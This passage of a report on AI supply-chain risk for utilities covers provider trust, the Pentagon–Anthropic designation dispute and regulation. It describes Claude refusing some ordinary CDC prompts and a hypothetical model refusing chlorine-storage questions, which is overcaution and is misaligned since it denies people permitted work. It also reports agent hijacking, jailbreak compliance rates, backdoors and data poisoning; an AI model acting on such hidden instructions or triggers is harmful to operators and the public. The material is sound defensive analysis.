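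Customers of a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra have no original weights to compare with. On the day it approves the service, the software company could save several answers to each of a few hundred engineering questions, then ask the same questions every week. If the answers clearly shifted, the company would know that something had changed and that it should repeat its safety tests. It still wouldn't know whether the model it approved was the one advertised.

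## Does it matter who the provider is?

A customer of a hosted model can't fully check what the service is running, so it has to rely on the provider. The provider's identity matters most when the provider can still see, change or switch off the model after the sale. It matters less when the operator runs a fixed copy of the model on its own machines, though the developer could have built something harmful into it before release.

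### Four reasons to distrust a provider

Someone who calls a provider untrustworthy may mean that it wants to do harm, that a government could force it to do harm, that it is careless about security, or that it keeps too much control over the product. A provider can have one of these problems without the others. For example, an honest company can be careless about security, and a company with good security can still receive a secret order from its government. How much each concern matters depends on how the operator gets the model.

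| Concern | Hosted service | Downloaded weights, run offline | Model inside a vendor's device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent to harm | Provider can read requests and give one chosen customer false answers | Developer could have planted a backdoor before release | Vendor could have planted a backdoor, or can add one in an update |
| Legal compulsion | A state can demand the logs or order a cut-off | A state could have interfered before release | A state can order a harmful update or an end to support |
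| Poor security | Intruders can read requests or change answers | The model may be easy to trick | Intruders can get in through the update server |
| Control after purchase | Complete | Almost none | As much as the network connection allows |

The utility's pump model belongs in the last column, because its provider sends updates to a server inside the plant. The engineers' assistant is harder to place. The base model's developer has no control over the copy that the software company downloaded. But the software company runs that copy on rented cloud machines, so to the utility the assistant is a hosted service.

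A supplier from the operator's own country can also misuse its control. In 2023, Polish security researchers reported that trains built by Newag, a Polish manufacturer, contained software that stopped them from running after a stay at a competitor's workshop. Newag denied adding it and sued the researchers.

### Huawei and exclusion by country

Huawei, the Chinese maker of telephone-network equipment, is the usual precedent for excluding a supplier because of its country. A 2018 law barred US agencies from buying its equipment. In 2020 the British government told phone companies to stop buying Huawei's 5G products and gave them until the end of 2027 to remove the ones they had.

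There is a case for excluding suppliers such as Huawei even without proof of wrongdoing. Network equipment needs regular updates from its maker, and no customer can inspect them all. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese organisations to support the state's intelligence work. Even if the state has never used that power over a supplier, it could do so in a conflict, when operators would have no time to replace the equipment. Replacing equipment after it is installed is also expensive. The US programme that pays small phone companies to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment needs about $5 billion.

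The British evidence about Huawei mostly concerned the company's competence. From 2010, a centre funded by Huawei and supervised by the British government inspected the company's code. It found serious defects, and for years it could not confirm that the code it had inspected was the code running in British networks, because Huawei's builds were not reproducible. The National Cyber Security Centre did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects. The 2020 ban came after US sanctions cut Huawei off from its usual chips, and British officials doubted they could vouch for the replacements.

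In January 2026, the European Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act that would let the EU identify countries that pose a cybersecurity concern, treat suppliers those countries control as high-risk, and keep those suppliers' components out of important systems in 18 critical sectors. Mobile network operators would have 36 months to remove these components. The proposal applies to information technology in general, so it could presumably cover AI models too.

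The Huawei argument applies well to a hosted model or a connected device but less well to weights that an operator runs offline, because they receive no updates and have no connection to their developer. Origin is also a weak proxy for what an operator wants to know. American law, too, can compel companies, for instance to give intelligence agencies the messages of foreign customers, so a European utility that switches from a Chinese service to an American one still has a provider that a foreign state can compel. And a model's origin can be hard to establish when the model has passed through a developer, a consultancy and a hobbyist.

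Excluding some providers can also leave an operator with worse choices. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies. A utility that rules them out may end up renting a hosted model and giving up control over its data and over which version it runs.

The strongest argument that the provider matters is that running a model offline does not remove a backdoor, and no test can rule one out. If two models do the job about equally well, a utility loses little by avoiding the one whose developer answers to a hostile government.

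### DeepSeek as an app and as a file

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, offers the same models through an app that runs on the company's servers and as weights that anyone can download. After the app became popular in January 2025, several governments restricted it. Italy's data-protection authority blocked it because DeepSeek had not adequately explained how it handled personal data. South Korea suspended new downloads for about two months, and Australia removed DeepSeek's products from government devices. Taiwan told government agencies and critical infrastructure operators not to use them.

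Most of the official reasons concerned data flowing to servers in China, which does not happen when an operator runs the weights itself. Microsoft, for example, forbids its employees to use the app but sells access to DeepSeek's weights on its own cloud. Poor security was another reason to avoid the app. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet, with more than a million log entries that included users' chats.

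The weights raise other problems. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. One test measured agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as an email. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow the attacker's instructions as those built on leading American models. In another test, CAISI added a common trick for getting around safety training to plainly malicious requests. The DeepSeek model complied with 94% of these requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

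CAISI has a stake in the result, since it belongs to a government that wants American AI to win, and the Commerce Secretary announced the findings in those terms. The size of the gaps still makes it unlikely that DeepSeek's models are as resistant as the American ones. But these are failures of competence, and CAISI did not report finding a backdoor or weights that sent data to China. The utility's assistant could be open to hijacking too, because it searches manuals written by other companies and scanned by a service.

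In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike reported something closer to sabotage. It gave 50 programming tasks to DeepSeek-R1 and added politically sensitive details to the prompts, such as who the program was for. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights itself, so filters on DeepSeek's servers could not have affected the answers. Another language model judged whether the code was secure.

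When the prompt included no added details, 19% of the programs the model wrote had a serious security flaw. This rose to 27.2% when the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. When the customer was Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, the model refused 45% of the requests, sometimes after planning the whole program in its written reasoning.

The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than the refusals, which are far too frequent to be due to chance. CrowdStrike ran each of the 50 tasks five times with each wording. With 250 runs per wording, the difference of 8 percentage points is about twice its standard error. CrowdStrike tried more than a hundred wordings, so chance alone would produce a few differences of that size.

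CrowdStrike suggested that the insecure code for Tibetans was a side effect of training, and did not claim that DeepSeek had taught the model to write it. Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training a model to follow them may have given it negative associations with certain words, which affect its code. This explanation is plausible but untested. An operator in Tibet would be harmed whether or not the effect was intended. A water utility elsewhere should worry more about the 19% rate of insecure code, which had nothing to do with politics.

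DeepSeek has since released newer models, so a utility considering one should repeat these tests instead of relying on results from 2025. The utility can run hijacking tests on models from any country.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In March 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, designated the American company Anthropic a supply-chain risk. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude language models since 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives the most detailed public account of what happened.

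In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. The Pentagon held that the military decides how to use its tools within the law, and that no vendor should have a veto.

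On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The second was a threat of legal compulsion by a state against a domestic company. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

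A four-page memo by Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating with Anthropic, set out the reasons. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also wrote that the risk had grown when Anthropic insisted on its terms and took the dispute to the press.

### Two laws and two rulings

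The Pentagon relied on two laws with different definitions of a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | The same first two, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
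| Court | Federal district court in California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: lawful, by 2 to 1 |
| Status in November 2026 | Blocked by a permanent injunction | In force; Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

In California, Anthropic gave evidence that it could not access, change or shut down a model once it was running on the Pentagon's systems, and could not see what users asked. The government offered nothing to contradict this. A deployed model does not change until a new one replaces it, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each replacement first. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

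Judge Rita Lin concluded that the Pentagon had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. She also found that the law was aimed at covert sabotage, not open disagreement over a contract, and that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the department used one by Michael instead. Michael had written "I think we are very close here" in an email to Anthropic about a draft contract the day after the designation.

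The D.C. Circuit accepted much of this but still ruled for the Pentagon. According to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that a company "manipulates" a model by training it to refuse certain tasks, whatever the company's motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as having "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions". The judges asked only whether Anthropic might restrict Claude in ways that prevented work the Pentagon considered necessary. They found no link between the designation and Anthropic's public statements, and accepted that a complete break with Anthropic was more practical than reviewing each use of Claude.

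In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that "manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts, as the words before it in the law do. Otherwise, the government could apply the label to any contractor that openly enforces terms it dislikes.

### A technical risk or a disagreement about terms?

By the time the courts ruled, little remained of the technical case specific to Anthropic. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that the government abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the Pentagon's version of Claude after deployment. The firm criticizes the ruling, but its account agrees with the California record on this point.

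Michael still attributes the designation to Anthropic's terms of service. In a television interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said that the terms rule out weapons development and battlefield management, so military suppliers can't use Claude for the work they do. The California record describes much narrower limits on the Pentagon, which could use Claude even for offensive cyber operations. According to the record, those limits were purely contractual because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

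The label therefore mostly described a disagreement about terms of use, but such a disagreement can have technical effects later. A developer that objects to a use can train its next model to refuse it, and a customer that depends on the model may have no substitute ready. Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the Trump administration, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier of critical AI creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

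In a mild example from the California record, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude in 2025. It refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Something similar could happen at a water utility if a model misclassified a question about storing chlorine as a request for help with a chemical weapon. Engineers would probably notice such refusals when they tested the model on ordinary questions.

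The appeals court's definition is too broad to help an operator choose between suppliers. The National Law Review points out that it could cover any provider that can cut off a customer for not paying and any developer that can send out an update. That describes nearly every software company. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports another objection, made in a brief by seventeen former national security officials, who fear that developers will avoid adding safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation.

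The remaining designation bars contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the Pentagon, but it does not ban the products across the federal government. A utility that supplies a military base might have to check whether its contract contains the restriction and whether any of its software uses Claude. On 18 November, the government asked the full court to refuse a rehearing, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to take the case because the circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

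### Updates without notice

Most customers of a hosted model are more likely to encounter an unannounced update than sabotage. In a 2023 study by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, GPT-4's score on a prime-number test fell from 84% to 51%. In the first version of the study, the score fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, but every number tested was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%.

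Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that this did not show a loss of ability. The older version nearly always guessed "prime" and the newer one nearly always guessed "not prime". Chen's group then added non-prime numbers to the test, and the 84% and 51% come from that fairer test. The group attributed part of the drop to the newer version being less likely to reason step by step when asked.

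The same study found that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that the newer version had only added formatting marks around its code. An engineer reading the answer would hardly have noticed them, but software that ran the code automatically would have stopped working. Their criticism is a good reason not to conclude that GPT-4 got worse, but the change would still have caused problems for an operator whose system relied on the old behaviour.

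### Losing access

Providers also retire models. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its chatbot in August 2025, on the day it released GPT-5, and restored it for paying users only after complaints. Businesses that connect their own software to a provider's model usually get months of notice, but they still have to test the replacement. An operator that has downloaded a model's weights can keep using them as long as it has suitable hardware and software.

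A provider can also cut off a single customer. In June 2025, Anthropic withdrew most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than five days' notice. The press had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, which makes programming tools, and one of Anthropic's founders said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf's users had done nothing to cause this. A utility could be affected in the same way if a rival of the model's developer bought the company that supplies the utility's AI assistant.

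Sometimes a government causes a provider to cut off a customer. In July 2025, Microsoft suspended the email and other services of Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara. The company was operating legally in India. It went to court, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after suspending them.

US agencies quickly lost access to Claude after Trump's order, though Anthropic was willing to keep supplying it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the federal personnel office blocked access immediately and the Treasury removed the models within a week. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause work that used them. The Pentagon, which used Claude in military systems, gave itself 180 days to stop. A utility could test how much it depends on an AI assistant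 by switching it off for a day and seeing which tasks stop.

### New owners

A change of ownership can raise any of the four concerns about a provider the utility has already approved. A new owner may answer to another government, spend less on security or end support for an unprofitable product. If a foreign equipment maker bought the pump model's provider, it would gain control of the provider's existing connection into the plant. The utility may learn of the sale only from the news, unless its contract requires notice.

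Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, which Nvidia confirmed in September 2026, is a much larger example. Nvidia makes most of the GPUs that run AI models, and would also own the site where many people download them. It has promised to keep the hub open. It could well improve security after the July break-in, since it has far more money than Hugging Face and already signs the models in its own catalogue. But it might favour models and file formats that suit its own chips, or have to block users in some countries to comply with American export rules.

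The software company can keep running its own copy of the assistant's model no matter who owns the hub, but it would still need the hub or another source for the next version.

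## What do laws and official guidance ask of operators?

None of the main cybersecurity and AI laws in force in the EU or the US requires an operator to find out what data a model was trained on or who altered its weights. Operators do have to manage their suppliers and report serious incidents. Some developers have to document their training data, but mostly for regulators or for companies that build products on their models. A utility's duties depend on where it is and what it supplies, and US law requires much less of a water utility than of an electricity company.

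| Rule | Whom it binds | Status in December 2026 | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 Directive (EU) | Medium and large operators in critical sectors | In force through national laws | €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover; less for some operators |
| AI Act, general-purpose models (EU) | Model developers | In force | €15 million or 3% |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting (EU) | Makers of hardware and software | In force since September 2026 | €15 million or 2.5% |
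| CIP standards (US) | Companies that own, run or use the high-voltage grid | In force | Over $1 million per violation per day |
| AI Act, high-risk systems (EU) | Providers and operators | From 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |
| Cyber Resilience Act, other duties (EU) | Makers of hardware and software | From 11 December 2027 | €15 million or 2.5% |
| CIRCIA, incident reporting (US) | Many operators in 16 sectors | Final text under review, no start date | Subpoena and court order |
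| Guidance from CISA and its partners | Nobody | Voluntary | None |

For most companies, the EU maximum is the higher of the two amounts.

### Duties already in force

NIS2 is the EU's main cybersecurity law for operators of energy, transport, water, health care and similar services. It requires them to manage risks from their direct suppliers, taking into account each supplier's weaknesses, the quality of its products and how securely it develops them. Senior managers must approve these measures and can be liable if the operator breaks the rules. For the engineers' assistant, the direct supplier is the software company. The consultancy and the hobbyist are one step further back in the supply chain, so the utility would have to ask the software company about them.

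The AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give companies that build on the model a description of its abilities, limits and training data, including the type and origin of the data. Nothing requires a software company that receives this description to pass it on to its utility customers.

This duty may not apply to anyone in the assistant's supply chain. The Act exempts developers who publish a model's weights under a free and open-source licence, unless the model is among the most powerful. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power that trained the original. The consultancy's fine-tuning would use far less than that, and the hobbyist did no training. The software company could therefore depend on three parties and have no legal right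 to this documentation from any of them.

Since September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of hardware and software to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a vulnerability in their product. They must also tell affected users. A backdoor that an attacker was using in the pump model would seem to count as one, since the Act defines a vulnerability broadly as a weakness that a threat can exploit.

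In the US, the strictest rules apply to the electricity grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which an industry body called NERC writes and enforces. One of them, CIP-013, requires utilities to have a written plan for managing supply-chain risks to their more important control systems. The plan must cover how vendors report incidents and known flaws, and how the utility verifies that software is genuine. A companion standard, CIP-010, requires utilities to check the source and integrity of software before installing it, if the vendor offers a way to do so. These rules address whether a file is the one the vendor released, but not how the vendor trained a model. Only utilities are subject to the standards, as Morgan Lewis' *FERC Adopts Standards to Reduce Supply Chain Cyber Risk* (2018) explains, so vendors can't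 be fined for breaking them.

Less important systems, such as those at many solar and wind farms, are exempt from CIP-013. Since April 2026, another standard has required their owners to know when a vendor is connected remotely and to be able to cut the connection. pv magazine USA's *Navigating the new NERC requirements for vendor remote access* (2026) reports that some operators can't tell whether a vendor is connected. The standard covers only two-way access, so it doesn't apply when a plant just sends readings to a vendor's model. FERC has since approved a further version with rules on passwords and intrusion detection, according to T&D World's *FERC Approves Rules to Strengthen Reliability of American Power Grid*.

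An executive order of August 2026 restricts foreign-produced equipment on lines of 69 kilovolts and above, and Ampyx Cyber's *Bulk-Power System Executive Order 2026* (2026) says it extends to software. The order does not exempt equipment already in place. The Energy Department has not yet settled what "foreign-produced" means, according to Ampyx Cyber's *EO 14421 RFI* (2026). That definition could determine whether the order restricts an AI model with several contributors in different countries.

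None of this applies to water utilities. American water systems that serve more than 3,300 people must assess the risks to their electronic systems every five years and certify to the Environmental Protection Agency that they have done so, but they don't need a plan for managing risks from suppliers like the one CIP-013 requires.

### Duties that start in December 2027

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. They will cover AI used as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's preamble describes such a component as one that directly protects the infrastructure or people but is not needed for the service to run. One example it gives is a system that monitors water pressure.

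The pump model probably falls outside this category as long as it only helps schedule maintenance, but it would probably be included if the utility let it shut down pumps to prevent a dangerous failure. The assistant is probably not a safety component, because it only answers questions.

The provider of a high-risk system must check whether its data is suitable, record where the data came from, and protect the system against data poisoning and tampering with the model. The provider must also describe the origin of the training data in a technical file, but this file is for the authorities. The operator receives instructions for use, which cover the training data only "when appropriate". For critical infrastructure, the provider assesses its own compliance, so no outside body has to inspect the file before the sale.

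The operator has to follow the instructions, assign competent staff to supervise the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If a serious incident occurs, the operator must inform the provider and the authorities. If the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, the report to the authorities is due within two days.

The rest of the Cyber Resilience Act begins to apply nine days after the high-risk duties do. Makers will have to keep an SBOM that lists at least the top-level components of each product. In the stack that Cesarano and Monperrus assembled, listing only direct dependencies could omit more than half the packages. The Act doesn't mention models or datasets in this context, and its definition of software refers to computer code, so a maker might argue that a file of weights needn't be listed. Makers must give the SBOM to the authorities on request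 but can choose whether customers see it.

### A rule that FERC dropped

In September 2024, FERC proposed requiring grid companies to check whether the information they receive from vendors is complete and accurate. The rule would also have covered vendors' statements about AI models. FERC (2025) dropped the proposal in Order No. 912, after sixteen sets of comments and a workshop.

Nobody at the workshop disputed that relying on a vendor's own answers is risky. The companies objected that they couldn't tell what evidence would satisfy an auditor, that checking every vendor would cost too much, and that they had too little influence to make vendors cooperate. They also said outside audits were expensive and not yet widely available. FERC was persuaded by these objections and left the checks voluntary. A grid company can therefore file a vendor's statement that its training data is clean, without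 any evidence, and still comply.

FERC ordered other changes instead, which NERC is now drafting. *2025-06 Project Update* (Johnson, 2026) describes a draft under which a company would need a new risk assessment if it installed a product more than 24 months after the last one, or 36 months for systems of medium importance. The company would also have to reassess products after installation, at regular intervals and when certain events occur. A vendor could replace the language model in its product several times in the up to two years between assessment and installation.

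NERC has to submit the new standard by 21 May 2027. The draft would take effect at the start of the first calendar quarter that begins at least 18 months after approval, so if NERC submits it on the deadline, companies won't have to comply before January 2029.

### Would a poisoned model be a reportable incident?

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022, will require operators to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. These requirements are not yet in effect. CISA sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October 2026, and it was still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House Review* (2026). The version CISA proposed in 2024 would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Poireault's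 *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026). These would include water systems serving more than 3,300 people.

As National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) describes the rule, an incident must "actually" jeopardise a computer system, or the information on it, without lawful authority. It must also be substantial, for example because it seriously affects safety or disrupts operations. Neither condition mentions AI, so whether a poisoned model counts depends on what happened:

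- An attacker triggers a backdoor in the pump model, and the utility loses a pump that the model had reported as healthy. This is probably reportable, because the attacker damaged the integrity of a system and disrupted the service.
- A scanner finds a backdoor in the assistant's model that nobody has used. This is probably not reportable by the utility, since there has been no substantial effect.
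- The pump model misses failures because a clerk deleted a work order by mistake. This is not a cyber incident, although the effect on the model could be the same as that of an attack.

The second case is the most worrying, because the same model may be running at hundreds of other utilities. A prompt report would let CISA warn them before anyone used the backdoor. CISA accepts voluntary reports, but a utility might hesitate to file one if it feared blame or was unsure of the scanner's result.

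The 72-hour reporting period starts only when the operator reasonably believes that a reportable incident has occurred. If a pump fails without warning, the crew will suspect a bad sensor or a weak model long before they suspect poisoned data. Because no test can reliably rule out a backdoor, the utility might never form the belief that starts the reporting period.

Several other reporting duties already apply. Grid companies must report successful attacks on their more important control systems within an hour of identifying them. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* notes that cleared defence contractors have 72 hours to report cyber incidents to the Pentagon. Listed companies must tell investors about an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. In the EU, NIS2 requires a first warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, including one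 that could cause severe disruption but has not yet done so. An operator that found a dormant backdoor in a model controlling its pumps might therefore have to report it in the EU but not in the US.

### What the guidance tells operators to demand

The guidance is voluntary but much more specific about AI than the laws are. CISA's December 2025 principles for AI in operational technology list what operators should demand from equipment vendors. The table compares these demands with the nearest binding rule.

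| What to demand from the vendor | Nearest binding rule |
|---|---|
| Explicit details of the AI features in a product | Instructions for use, for high-risk systems in the EU from December 2027 |
| An SBOM, and information on where the models run | EU makers must keep an SBOM from December 2027 but needn't share it |
| Notice if the vendor finds that the AI can give bad advice or take a wrong action | EU makers must report exploited flaws and severe security incidents |
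| A policy on how the vendor uses, sends and stores the plant's data | The EU's Data Act requires a contract before a maker uses readings from connected equipment |
| Operation on site, without constant internet access | None |
| Operator control over when AI features are on or off | High-risk systems in the EU must let a person stop them, from December 2027 |

The notice about bad advice covers much more than an ordinary security warning. If the provider discovered that the pump model misses failures in sewage pumps, the utility would want to know the same day, even though there would be no attacker and no security flaw to exploit.

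CISA also recommends sending data out of the plant to the model, so that the model has no lasting access to the control network. That would suit the pump model, which only needs to read sensor values. If AI controls equipment, CISA wants a person to approve its actions and the system to be able to fall back on ordinary automation or manual control. This works only if staff can still run the plant by hand, so CISA advises training them to check AI output against other sensors or their own senses. It also warns that a model trained on a plant's readings may retain traces of them long after the readings would have been deleted, which is a reason to settle how the data may be used before the first training run.

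The supply-chain guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners lists key questions for each type of risk. For data, a buyer should ask where the provider gets its training data and how it makes sure that nobody has tampered with it. For models, the questions include how the provider verifies that a saved model is not compromised, how it knows that nobody has maliciously modified the model, and how it makes sure that no malware is hidden in the weights.

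A provider can answer some of these questions much better than others. It can show that it stores its models in a format without executable code and produce a signed hash of the file it released. An honest provider could describe its data sources and filters but couldn't promise that the data is free of poisoning. If a provider says it is certain that its model has no backdoor, the utility should trust its other answers less.

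The guidance also suggests keeping a register of the exact model versions the organisation has tested and approved. This costs little and would have helped anyone who needed to check a file after the break-in at Hugging Face. Another suggestion is to train several models on different data and compare their answers, since those of a poisoned model may stand out. The pump model's provider could do this cheaply, but few companies could afford it for a language model.

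According to the Australian guidance, attackers are already poisoning training data, and several organisations have been victims. The guidance doesn't name them or say whether the attacks reached a model in use. This is reason to take the risk seriously, but it isn't enough evidence to show how common such attacks are.

### A language model that arrives in an update

Suppose a water utility's control room uses a program to display tank levels, and the program's maker adds a language model in a routine update. Engineers can now ask the model why an alarm went off and how to respond. The utility approved the program years ago and did not ask for the new feature.

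No federal rule requires a U.S. water utility's vendor to announce the change, or the utility to assess it. The utility would have to rely on its contract or on someone reading the release notes.

An American electricity company has a better chance of noticing that a language model has been added to its software. CIP-010 requires it to record a baseline for its more important systems, including the versions of installed software, and to manage changes to that baseline. If the model came in a new version of the program, staff would have to check the update's source and its effect on security controls. They would know that the version had changed, but not necessarily that the new one contained a language model.

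The model might instead run on the vendor's servers, and the vendor could switch it on without changing the installed program. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* (2026) says a model update can change a tool's behaviour without changing the baseline, so the company may never review the update in its change process. The consultancy advises utilities on these standards, but its argument seems right, because a baseline records versions and settings, not the program's advice. The network staff might notice the feature first if it needed a new connection through the firewall, but even they might miss it if the vendor already had one. FERC's staff have begun to look at AI tools in their audits, according to Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* (2026), which says the 2026 report raises the issue of how much access such tools have.

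The draft version of CIP-013 could help here, because it requires a reassessment after certain events. Commenters on FERC's proposal mostly suggested triggers such as a change of ownership or a newly discovered flaw. Idaho Power, a utility, also mentioned significant advances in technology. Each company will probably choose its own triggers, and could include "the vendor introduces or replaces an AI model."

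In the EU, the engineer at the screen would probably notice the language model, because since August 2026 the AI Act has required providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will also require makers to deliver security updates separately from new features where that is technically feasible. The utility could then install the security fixes and decline the language model. Today it may have to take both or leave a known flaw unfixed.

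Whether the high-risk duties apply would depend on what the model does. If it only explains alarms, the vendor can argue that it isn't a safety component. That argument would be much harder to make if the model decided which alarms the engineers see.

### Too weak or too burdensome?

Those who find the rules too weak point to how the industry writes them. Energy Central's *FERC orders major changes in CIP-013* argues that the drafters kept the first supply-chain standard bland so that it would pass in time. FERC had given NERC only one year to produce it, and approval alone usually takes about a year because companies vote on a standard several times. Secure the Grid, an advocacy group, asked FERC to require testing of all imported equipment and to extend the rules to less important systems. FERC declined both requests, saying they went beyond what it had proposed.

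Opponents worry mainly about cost. Public power utilities called the proposed checks on vendor information too costly and unmanageable. Trade associations feared that a strict deadline for new assessments could stop a company from using a spare part in an emergency. FERC still included spare parts, and didn't believe this would harm reliability.

Companies have similarly objected to CIRCIA's scope, cost and overlap with other reporting duties, and CISA has acknowledged their comments. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross says much attention went into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Nobody outside the government can check this until CISA publishes the rule.

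Unverified answers from vendors are weak evidence, but a small utility can't make a large developer open its records. The American grid rules put the duty on the utility because FERC's authority over reliability covers the companies that own, run or use the grid, not their vendors. The EU's newer laws put more of the burden on makers and developers, who have the information. That seems better, although operators will benefit less than they could as long as the most useful documents go only to regulators.

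Several people at FERC's workshop proposed a shared library of vendor information, and FERC encouraged NERC to consider it. One well-funded body could then question each vendor once on behalf of hundreds of utilities, and would have more influence than any single utility. Amazon Web Services, which supplies the industry, wanted companies to rely on existing security certificates. These may provide little information about AI, since a certificate for a vendor's access controls doesn't cover where its training data came from.

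## How can an operator decide whether to use a model?

No law or test will tell the utility that a model is safe, so it has to decide while part of the model's history is still unknown. It can work through five questions in this order:

1. What is the worst that a wrong output could do, at the worst possible moment?
2. What can the provider show about the model?
3. What remains unverified?
4. Can the design of the plant limit the harm if the unverified part turns out to be bad?
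5. How would the utility stop using the model?

A utility needs more evidence and protection when a model could cause more harm. If a model that drafts billing letters makes a mistake, the utility can apologize. The utility needs far better evidence for a model that can start a pump, even if both models come from the same provider.

### Why the worst outcome comes first

Safety engineers often start with the accident they want to prevent and work back to its causes. Idaho National Laboratory (INL), a US government research centre, does the same for cyberattacks. *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering* (Oberhaus, 2025) describes how INL researchers spent years closing weaknesses in energy systems before concluding that nobody could close them all. Their method therefore assumes that a skilled attacker will get in. Engineers choose the functions that must not fail, map what those functions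 depend on, work out how an attacker would reach them, and block those routes. At one natural gas company, this narrowed the focus from thousands of miles of pipeline to a handful of compressor stations and digital devices. INL calls its first trial, with Florida Power and Light, a success, but Oberhaus gives no measurements.

*Cyber-Informed Engineering Water Booster Pump Station Case Study Slides* (Lampe and Wright, 2024) applies a related INL method to a fictional water utility that wants to control its pumps from the cloud. The vendor does well in the security review because it supplies an SBOM, patches its software regularly and uses a reputable cloud host. The engineers then ask what an attacker who got past these protections could do, and find that switching the pumps on and off rapidly could put the station out of service for 18 months. The review missed this because it examined the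 vendor and not the pumps. A timer relay with no network connection would prevent the rapid switching, whoever sent the commands.

INL's list of twelve principles puts engineered controls second and supplier checks ninth. Buyers who follow ordinary supply-chain practice question the provider earlier, and the five questions above follow that order too, because asking costs less than altering a pump station. If a provider can't name its base model, design work for that model may not be worthwhile. Engineers should still design the limits without relying on the provider's answers.

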